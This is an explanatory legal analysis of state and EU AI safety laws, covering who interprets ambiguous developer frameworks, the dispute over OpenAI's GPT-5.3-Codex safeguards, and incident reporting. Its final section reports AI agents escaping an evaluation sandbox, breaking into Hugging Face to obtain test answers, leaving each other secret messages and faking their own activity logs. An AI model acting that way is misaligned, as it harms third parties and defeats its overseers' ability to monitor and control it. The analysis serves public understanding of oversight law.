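# Who interprets ambiguous AI safety commitments once they become law

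## Which AI safety commitments are now law, and where is their wording unclear?

An AI safety commitment is a developer's public promise about how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first well-known set in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These commitments were voluntary, and each company decided what its own meant and could rewrite them when it liked.

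California now requires the largest AI developers to keep their safety commitments. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union regulates the same class of models differently. Once breaking a commitment carries a penalty, someone has to decide what it means, and much of the wording in these laws and company documents is unclear.

### From company policy to legal duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The legislature found that the major developers already published safety policies voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. It attached legal duties to the kind of document the companies were already producing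 rather than writing a safety standard of its own.

Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer's central duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The duty covers the developer's conduct as well as the document, and the penalty clause applies to a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model before release, and then skips the tests for one model, it has broken California law, even though the state's legislators never voted to require outside testing.

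SB 53 lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address. The framework must describe how the developer approaches, among other things, the thresholds at which it treats a model as dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the risks of using its models inside the company. The law sets no minimum level of safety for any of the ten topics, so a developer that promises little has less to live up to than one that promises a lot. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, includes the proper level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes as it implements the law. John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute defends the general design in the institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), arguing that mandatory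 transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

Everything in a framework revolves around catastrophic risk, which has a long definition. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things in it:

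- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Legislators excluded some cases, such as information available elsewhere in much the same form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

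Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers must not make such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

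New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the whole article with one very close to California's, so older summaries give thresholds and penalties that no longer apply. It also removed the boldest provision of the bill that first passed, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* contrasts that standard with California's approach.

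New York's wording still differs slightly from California's: it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each topic, while California requires them to describe how they "approach" it. New York may therefore require an account of actual practice where California would accept an account of general method, or the drafters may have intended no difference in meaning. No court can have ruled on this, because the New York article doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

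Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Most of the act follows California's law almost word for word. The main addition is a yearly audit, starting in 2028, for which each large developer must hire an independent third party with no financial interest in the company. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, and describe any material deviations.

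The EU's AI Act imposes duties that do not depend on a company's promises. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk", meaning broadly the most capable models, whose reach or effects could do large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk in the American statutes and has no minimum number of victims or dollar amount. *Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy of the text, requires providers to evaluate the model with tools "reflecting the state of the art", assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep cybersecurity at an "adequate" level. Providers may rely on an official code of practice to show that they comply, until a European technical standard replaces it.

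| Law | Who must comply | Duties start | Who enforces | Who may make rules | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; framework duty only if group revenue passed $500 million the year before | 1 January 2026 | Attorney general | Office of Emergency Services, only to accept equivalent federal incident-reporting rules | $1 million per violation |
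| New York, RAISE Act | Same two tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general; an office in the Department of Financial Services for missing or false company filings | That office, for the whole article | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same two tests | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 | Attorney general; the state emergency management agency for missing or false company filings | No general power; the agency may designate equivalent federal rules | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
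| EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025; generally 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then | European Commission, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026 | European Commission, which may amend the thresholds | 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The European dates come from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) and the fines from the European Commission's *Article 101*. For a company with €10 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum European fine is €300 million, while a Californian court can impose at most $1 million per violation. How many violations one lapse amounts to is open to interpretation. In the three states, smaller companies that train a frontier model must also report incidents and publish transparency reports,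 but the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers.

California chose to limit rulemaking under SB 53. Earlier drafts would have let the attorney general make rules on key definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. In the final version, the Department of Technology sends yearly recommendations to the legislature, and only the legislature can change a definition.

### Do these laws require proof that a model is safe?

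In some hazardous industries, engineers must write a safety case before operating a system. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim and gives reasons for it, with evidence for each reason. For an AI model, the claim might be that the public version cannot give a novice serious help with making a pathogen. The reasons might be that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge and that filters catch requests for the rest, and the evidence would be test results on both. Usually someone else, often a regulator, reviews the argument and can find it inadequate.

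None of the three state acts requires a developer to argue that its model is safe enough, or an official to agree before release. A large developer must assess catastrophic risk as its framework specifies, publish summaries of the results, and describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides to release a model. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company followed the rules and whether its internal controls work, not whether the model is safe. New York's deleted ban on unreasonable risk would have come closer to requiring a safety argument, since a developer accused of breaking it would have had to defend the safety of the model itself.

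Safety cases can still become compulsory in these states. If a developer promises in its own framework to write one before certain releases, the duty to comply with the framework makes that promise legally binding.

The EU Act's nearest equivalent to a safety case is in Article 55. A provider that neither follows an approved code of practice nor meets a European standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". This has most of the parts of a safety case, including an assessor that can find the argument inadequate. The provider has to show that it complies with its duties, not that its model is safe, but one of those duties is to mitigate systemic risk, so in practice the two arguments would overlap a good deal.

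### Where the wording is unclear

Some of the uncertainty comes from broad legal standards in the statutes. The most important is "foreseeable and material risk", which sets the boundary of catastrophic risk in all three states. Legislators set thresholds for the harm, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion, but not for its probability. None of the three acts defines "foreseeable" or "material", so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a disaster would count, or a one-in-a-million chance. One type of critical safety incident involves a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Written out in full, that means a material increase in a material risk of materially contributing to mass harm. A company has to apply this test within days to an event that its engineers may still be trying to understand.

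Vague standards of this sort are common in law and often deliberate. A legislature cannot list every way a future model might hurt people, so it uses a flexible word and leaves later readers to interpret it. California's legislators instructed those readers that the act "shall be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". This favours broad readings over narrow ones, but it doesn't define "material" as a percentage.

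Technical thresholds look much firmer. All three states set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of training. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI that predates SB 53, explains that training compute is an appealing measure because people can measure and verify it, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. Yet the total also includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", so it depends partly on what counts as "material". How to count the operations is also disputed. The paper adds that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a company can comply with the threshold and still defeat its purpose. As training methods improve, dangerous models may fall below the threshold.

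The European Commission's *Article 51* places a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities". Passing 10²⁵ operations only creates a presumption that it does, and a model below that threshold can still qualify on the basis of "appropriate technical tools and methodologies". A provider therefore can't determine a model's class from the number of operations alone, because someone has to decide which tools are appropriate.

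The most unusual uncertainty comes from wording that the developer wrote itself. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a highly capable model. That phrase is ordinary in a corporate policy, but a court that might enforce it would need to know how to measure sufficiency, what to compare it with, and whose judgment counts. An early dispute under SB 53, over OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned this kind of language.

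Companies wrote these documents for the public, their own staff and partly for competitors, not as legislation, and often left themselves flexibility. With no committee reports or floor debates to consult, the only evidence of what a phrase was supposed to mean is the recollections of a company that may now face a penalty. Developers may redact parts of a framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so outsiders may be arguing over a text they cannot read in full.

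Under the state acts, a developer must issue a new transparency report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of an existing model, and its framework must describe how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need one. The developer therefore writes a test for its own legal duty. It is not obvious from the text whether a court would have to accept that test if it seemed far too lenient.

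### Meaning, application and deference

Most arguments about unclear law involve both a question of meaning and a question of application, and it helps to separate them. One question of meaning is whether "foreseeable" covers only dangers that the developer's own staff had noticed, or also dangers that a careful developer in the same position would have noticed. The answer should be the same for every company. If the wider reading is right, and a company had certain test results in March and a disaster in June, then whether the disaster was foreseeable is a question of application. The answer depends on evidence about which tests the company ran, what they showed and who saw them, so it may not settle the next case.

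The distinction matters because legal systems often give the two questions to different people, and because a court may respect an expert body's view more on one than on the other. The two questions are not always easy to separate. Under all three state acts, a developer is not liable for a false statement that it made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances", but little in that phrase can be defined until the circumstances are known. This excuse covers only statements, and nothing in the acts extends it to a developer that sincerely misread its own framework and so failed to follow it.

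A court defers when it accepts another body's reading of a law, such as a government agency's, because of who that body is. A judge who defers may think a different reading is somewhat better but still adopt the agency's because the legislature gave the agency the job or because its staff know the subject. Under independent judgment, the judge decides what the law means and gives weight to an agency's view only as far as it is persuasive. American federal courts long practised a strong form of deference to agencies, called *Chevron* deference, until the Supreme Court ended it. State courts have their own rules. Deference usually concerns public bodies, so it is an open question whether courts would give any similar treatment to a private company's reading of a framework it wrote.

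### The possible interpreters

The developer is the first interpreter of these commitments and, most of the time, the only one. Its staff decide whether a test result crosses a threshold, whether a safeguard is good enough and whether an odd event counts as an incident, usually before anyone outside the company knows the question has come up. From 2028, an independent auditor will review some of those decisions in Illinois.

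Agencies interpret the laws next, and their powers differ widely. California's Office of Emergency Services and the Illinois emergency management agency mostly receive and review reports. New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can also issue rules. The European Commission can amend the thresholds, assess a provider's explanations, investigate and impose fines. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Commission's AI Office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", so much of the interpretation may happen in meetings and correspondence that never reach a court.

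In California, New York and Illinois, the attorney general decides whether to seek the main penalties. The New York and Illinois acts expressly give private parties no right to sue over violations, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. In deciding whether to sue, the attorney general adopts a reading of the law, even if the office never publishes its reasons.

If a case goes ahead, a judge has to interpret the statute and perhaps the framework. A jury may decide some disputed facts if the parties have a right to one. In Europe, a fined provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

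A California court could also face these questions in a case the attorney general didn't bring. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report their employer with "reasonable cause to believe" that it has broken the act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. To decide whether the employee's belief was reasonable, the judge would need at least a rough view of what the act and the employer's safety framework required.

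## Who decides what a developer's own safety framework means?

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it. The two disagreed about the meaning of one line in the safety framework that OpenAI had published in April 2025.

### The accusation against OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, alleged that this required OpenAI to have special safeguards against misalignment, and that the company released the model without them. A misaligned model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. If the group was right, OpenAI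 violated SB 53 by failing to comply with its own framework.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, quoted a company spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". According to OpenAI, the safeguards are required only when a model combines high cyber capability with long-range autonomy (the ability to operate independently over long periods), and GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

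The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Under that policy, the office can drop a case, or never open one, without telling anybody how it interpreted the disputed line. In July, other experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguard, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) described the February dispute as a claim that OpenAI had denied.

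An auditor might have said sooner what a developer's framework means. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

A court would also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that SB 53 required OpenAI to follow. It fits the statutory definition fairly well because it is a set of written protocols for managing catastrophic risks. But it defines "severe harm" much more narrowly than the law defines catastrophic risk, as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI argued about the wording and did not claim that its critics had the wrong document.

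### The disputed line

The main table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each dangerous ability, and lists a risk and some safeguards for each threshold. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". SB 53 leaves developers to define thresholds like these and then holds them to what those definitions require. A judge may now have to decide which targets count as "reasonably hardened", a phrase engineers chose to guide colleagues.

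The safeguards for a High cyber model appear under the heading "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". The disputed entry begins "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", refers to an appendix, and ends "for large-scale internal deployment". It doesn't mention autonomy.

Autonomy appears in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. OpenAI wrote there that "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models able to bypass its sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to track and mitigate all other risks. OpenAI applies that phrase to the safeguard column too, so that the duty arises only for a model with both abilities. On the rival reading, the phrase gives one reason for the safeguard, and the duty arises once a model is High in cybersecurity and is used on a large scale inside the company.

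OpenAI explained its reading in a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report it published with the model. The company said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that High cyber capability was enough by itself. It gave its "intended meaning" and promised to make it more explicit in future versions.

### What OpenAI knew about the model

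OpenAI measured cyber ability with three sets of tests: professional hacking puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and multi-step attacks on an imitation network. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the company's thresholds on all three. It completed 80% of the network scenarios, against 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Passing all three is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, in OpenAI's view. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was High but could not rule that out, so it treated the model as High.

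This leaves room for another defence, that the safeguards are required only when a model actually is High. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group can find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. These options do not include treating a model as High without deciding whether it is. A court might hesitate to penalise a company for a precaution it took voluntarily. But OpenAI also wrote in the system card that the launch was "activating the associated safeguards", which would make it awkward to argue that none were required.

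OpenAI was also unsure whether the model was capable of long-range autonomy, but in this case it found no evidence of the ability and proceeded as if the model lacked it. It had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies, such as a benchmark called TerminalBench.

Some outside evidence supports that conclusion. The security firm Irregular, which tested the model, found persistent weaknesses in long-horizon planning, and the model completed none of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios (Irregular's *Model Evaluation*). But OpenAI itself wrote that the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. The Midas Project also pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks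 autonomously. The framework's definition requires more than any of this evidence shows, because the model must be able to carry out a long sequence of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction.

As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex models for five months, but only after the fact. The company conceded that such monitoring does not prevent harm in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report", the document in which its framework requires it to assess safeguards. If the framework already required misalignment safeguards, monitoring alone did not meet that requirement.

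### Parsing the line as a court might

The grammar favours the critics. The phrase about autonomy is in a different cell from the disputed safeguard and describes a danger. The safeguard has its own condition, "for large-scale internal deployment", so the drafters evidently put conditions in the safeguard column when they wanted them. OpenAI's best answer is that people read tables across each row. The heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row that involves a model escaping its controls is the one that mentions autonomy.

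The rest of the document makes that answer harder to accept. An appendix lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that it meets the High standard against misalignment. The first is that the model lacks autonomous capability, and the suggested evidence is an evaluation of long-range autonomy. The framework therefore already covers models that aren't autonomous, by letting them meet the standard on that ground. High cyber capability is the only threshold in the main table that explicitly calls for these safeguards. If the standard applied only to models with long-range autonomy, the first claim would have almost no use, and courts generally avoid readings that make part of a text redundant.

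A second table gives the critics weaker support. It lists long-range autonomy as a subject for further research, and its response is to require a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category. If that response applies to every High model, GPT-5.3-Codex needed a report. If it applies only to autonomous models, it already covers those with High cyber capability, and the separate cyber entry adds little unless it covers more models. But OpenAI headed the column "Potential response", and a judge may not want to base a firm duty on that heading.

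The safeguard is meant to stop a model from defeating the controls that OpenAI relies on for every other risk. A model that cannot act for long without help is less likely to do this, so exempting such models makes sense if the company can identify them. OpenAI's reading would have exempted them even though the company had no reliable way to measure how long a model can act without help.

OpenAI's earlier conduct doesn't help it much either. In the November 2025 system card for a previous model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company predicted that models would cross the High cyber threshold "in the near future". It then had more than two months to correct the wording before it mattered, but announced its intended meaning only on the day of the release. Drafts and emails from early 2025 would be better evidence of what the drafters meant.

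The more natural reading of the text as a whole is that it requires the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's stronger defence is that it met the standard because the model lacked autonomy. That defence would need evaluations showing that the model could not act autonomously, and by its own account OpenAI had only proxies.

### Four ways to read a rule written by the party it binds

A judge who found two readings of a line in a developer's framework equally plausible would need some principle for choosing between them. SB 53 provides none for frameworks. It requires the act itself to be construed liberally, but it is unclear whether that extends to a document written by a company.

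One option is to defer to the developer that wrote the framework. OpenAI's reading of the line would then prevail, provided that its account of what it intended was sincere. The case for deference is that the legislature let developers design their own frameworks and that OpenAI's staff understand the subject better than a judge does. The framework also gives OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group the "final determination" where it is ambiguous whether a model is covered. American courts sometimes respect such clauses. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that an employee benefit plan can secure deference for its administrator by giving the administrator discretion to interpret the plan. OpenAI's clause is much narrower and does not cover the meaning of the safeguards.

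The main objection to deferring to a developer's reading of its own framework is that the developer is also the defendant. Federal courts sometimes defer to an agency's reading of its own rules, but the agency isn't the one facing the penalty. If courts accepted a developer's later account of its intentions whenever the text was unclear, the duty to "comply with" a framework would bind only companies that had written very clearly. Deference makes more sense when the question is how a framework applies to particular facts. Whether a set of test results shows long-range autonomy is partly a technical judgment, and a court could respect a careful answer from OpenAI's experts while deciding for itself what the framework required.

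A rule from contract law supports the opposite reading. Under section 1654 of California's Civil Code, if other rules of interpretation leave a contract uncertain, courts read it against the party that caused the uncertainty. Under this rule, the safeguards were required. The reason for the rule applies well here, because OpenAI wrote the line alone, called it ambiguous and could have changed it at any time. But the legal basis is weaker, because a framework is not a contract and the state did not bargain over its terms. The rule is also a last resort, so a court would first try to settle the meaning from text, context and purpose. And courts are usually reluctant to impose a punishment, such as a civil penalty, for breaking an unclear rule. OpenAI could make that argument, but since it wrote the line itself, it would struggle to claim that it lacked warning.

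A judge could instead ask what a reasonable member of the public would have understood. This test suits a law whose stated aims include public trust and transparency. It is similar to section 1649 of the Civil Code, which gives an uncertain promise the meaning that the promisor believed the other party understood. Most of the available public readings support the critics. Gallagher, who presents the Midas Project's case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler also found the language unambiguous. A post on the forum LessWrong about the 2025 version, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, listed misalignment safeguards among the consequences of High cyber capability, but added "probably".

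These readers are not typical of the public. Most people will never open the framework, and those who study its tables tend to be specialists or campaigners. Calvin's organisation co-sponsored SB 53 under its earlier name, Encode Justice. A court using this test would have to choose a hypothetical reader, and an informed outsider who follows AI safety seems fairer than a random Californian or an OpenAI engineer.

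The last approach treats the framework like a condition in a permit. A factory with a discharge permit must meet the limits written in it, and its managers can't excuse a violation by saying they understood a limit differently. On this approach, OpenAI needed safeguards that met the appendix's standard before using the model on a large scale internally, and the case would depend on evidence about that use and about the model's autonomy. SB 53's wording supports the comparison, because it penalizes failure to comply without requiring that the failure be deliberate.

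A regulator approves a permit, and usually drafts it, but no official approved OpenAI's framework. Much of the framework is also looser than a permit. OpenAI calls the safeguards "guidelines", describes its examples as illustrative, and lets its leadership make all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks". Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) defend the claim in their title, *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. If they are right, OpenAI could argue that it complies whenever its leadership decides to go ahead. A court would probably resist this argument, because it would leave almost nothing of the statutory duty to enforce.

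A judge can combine approaches in a single case. The judge would most likely start with the published words, as with a permit, and interpret them against the developer that drafted them only if real doubt remains. The judge could then consider that doubt when setting the penalty, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as scaled to the severity of the violation.

### Misleading statements and honest mistakes

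OpenAI's public statements raise a separate issue because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework. The enacted text, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable. An honest but careless statement is therefore not exempt, nor is a defensible one that the company knew to be wrong. Legislators added the exemption late, in one of the amendments that narrowed the bill.

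Two of OpenAI's statements could come under this rule. One is the spokesperson's statement that OpenAI was confident it was complying with SB 53. The other is the announcement, in the system card's introduction, that OpenAI was activating the safeguards associated with High cyber capability. A reader who stopped there could easily have assumed that these included the misalignment safeguards. The note about ambiguity, much later in the card, corrects that impression, and a court would have to decide whether a correction so far from the original claim was enough.

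For both, the judge would only need to ask whether OpenAI honestly held its reading of the table and whether a sensible company could have held it, without finding the one correct reading. The note helps OpenAI, because a company trying to mislead people would be unlikely to draw attention to the problem. But since the exemption covers only statements, a court could excuse OpenAI for saying that it had followed its framework and still penalise the company for not following it.

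The admissions in the note would help the attorney general on that second charge. In the same part of the system card, OpenAI admitted that its wording was unclear, that it could not measure autonomy well and that its monitoring fell short of the standard for a Safeguards Report.

### Can a company cure an ambiguity by rewriting its framework?

SB 53 lets a developer change its framework at any time without official approval, as long as it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. The act doesn't require the new version to be as strict as the old one, and it sets no standard for an adequate justification. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little.

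A company can rewrite its framework to settle what it must do from then on. The rewrite helps much less with a model already released, because the company had to comply with the framework in force at the time. For such a model, OpenAI would have to say that its February note clarified what the line had always meant. The 30-day rule for material modifications would then not apply, but a court would still have to agree that the old text could be read that way. If the note changed the meaning, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had until 7 March to publish a new version with a justification.

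Read literally, the act's 30-day period for publishing changes might allow a company to change its framework on Monday, release a model under the new terms on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. The better reading is probably that a developer must comply with the published version, because the same sentence of the act imposes the duties to publish and to comply. Otherwise, nobody outside the company could check on the day of a release whether it complied with the framework.

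On 28 May 2026, sixteen weeks after the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which states that it is the company's frontier AI framework under the California act. The document does not contain the disputed line. It describes a tier of cyber ability in nearly the same words as the old High threshold, but it does not tie misalignment safeguards to that tier. OpenAI instead promises to apply "appropriate safety mitigations" and not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels. The framework calls most of its tiers for loss of control "exploratory".

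This removes the specific promise, and with it the question of whether High cyber capability is enough to trigger the safeguard. A court would instead have to decide what is "appropriate" and "acceptable", which gives a developer more room to defend its choices. Anthropic had also published a separate compliance framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, keeping its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher calls the compliance framework "significantly thinner" and objects that it attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers.

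It is unclear whether a company can move its detailed promises out of the law's reach this way. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, and the Preparedness Framework still seems to fit the definition. OpenAI still calls it the "foundation" of its approach and says the two documents "together" describe its practices. The attorney general could argue that both are binding. OpenAI could answer that the act refers to a single framework, which the developer writes and publishes to comply with the act, and that treating every internal policy as law would discourage companies from promising more than the minimum.

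The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid because it covers any material statement a developer makes, in any document, about how it manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI tells the public that it follows the Preparedness Framework and then departs from it without saying so, it could break SB 53 even if the Frontier Governance Framework is the only framework the law requires it to follow.

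## Who decides whether an AI incident must be reported?

California's legislators defined the "critical safety incidents" that must be reported under SB 53, whereas OpenAI wrote the line in its framework that the Midas Project accused it of breaking. In July 2026, about six months after the law took effect, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and it was far from clear that the legislators' definition covered the break-in.

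### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had breached its systems. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that the attackers were its own models. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI had been measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment with no internet access. The models escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

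OpenAI's models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to a Politico article quoted in the California Assembly background paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own test. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities.

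More details emerged in late August, when two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, METR and Redwood Research, published a report. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and that 700 of them had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded.

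Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and on 30 July disclosed three similar incidents, in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. Meta also disclosed one. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a case the company had not disclosed, in which agents had hijacked a German website in May.

### What counts as a critical safety incident?

A frontier developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, under the statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York and Illinois define the term identically, but their laws were not yet in force in July. There are four categories:

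1. someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

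Only the fourth category could cover the July attack. The third seems to fit models that escape from a test, but it requires an injury, and the attack hurt nobody. The attack also caused far less than $1 billion of damage.

Some accounts of the law omit the fourth category. The Assembly's background paper for legislators described a duty to report incidents resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED described the duty in much the same way. Under that summary, the July incident was clearly not reportable. Arnold and Llerena, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, examined the fourth category and found room for argument about each of its three conditions.

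### Did the models deceive OpenAI?

Arnold and Llerena's case for calling the models' behavior deceptive is that they got past their restrictions and then tried to pass OpenAI's test with stolen answers. But the models may simply have used every available means of solving the task. Deception is hard to define for an AI system, especially if the definition depends on what the system intended. In July there was also no public information on whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

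The August investigation largely filled that gap by revealing the faked logs, so the first condition was probably met. A developer monitors its agents partly by reading their logs, so an agent that fakes a log misleads the developer about what it has done. OpenAI could still argue that the statute requires deception "to subvert" its controls or monitoring, and that an agent might falsify a log for another reason, such as to get a better score. But that reading would make the category very hard to apply, because outsiders can rarely establish an agent's purpose and the developer is unlikely to volunteer evidence of it.

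### Was the evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour?

The models escaped during an evaluation that OpenAI was running. KQED concluded that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of evaluation. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get around its controls. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking ability on a specific task in a controlled environment, and as far as they knew, nobody had designed it to produce an attack on a real company.

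The best counterargument relies on a broader description of the behaviour. OpenAI had told its models to defeat security measures and had removed the filters that would have stopped them. On that description, defeating the sandbox was the same kind of behaviour, aimed at a target OpenAI had not intended. The legislature's findings, in AGORA's copy of the act, give this argument some support, because they describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the "post-deployment impacts" of AI, and at least one of these models had not been deployed to the public.

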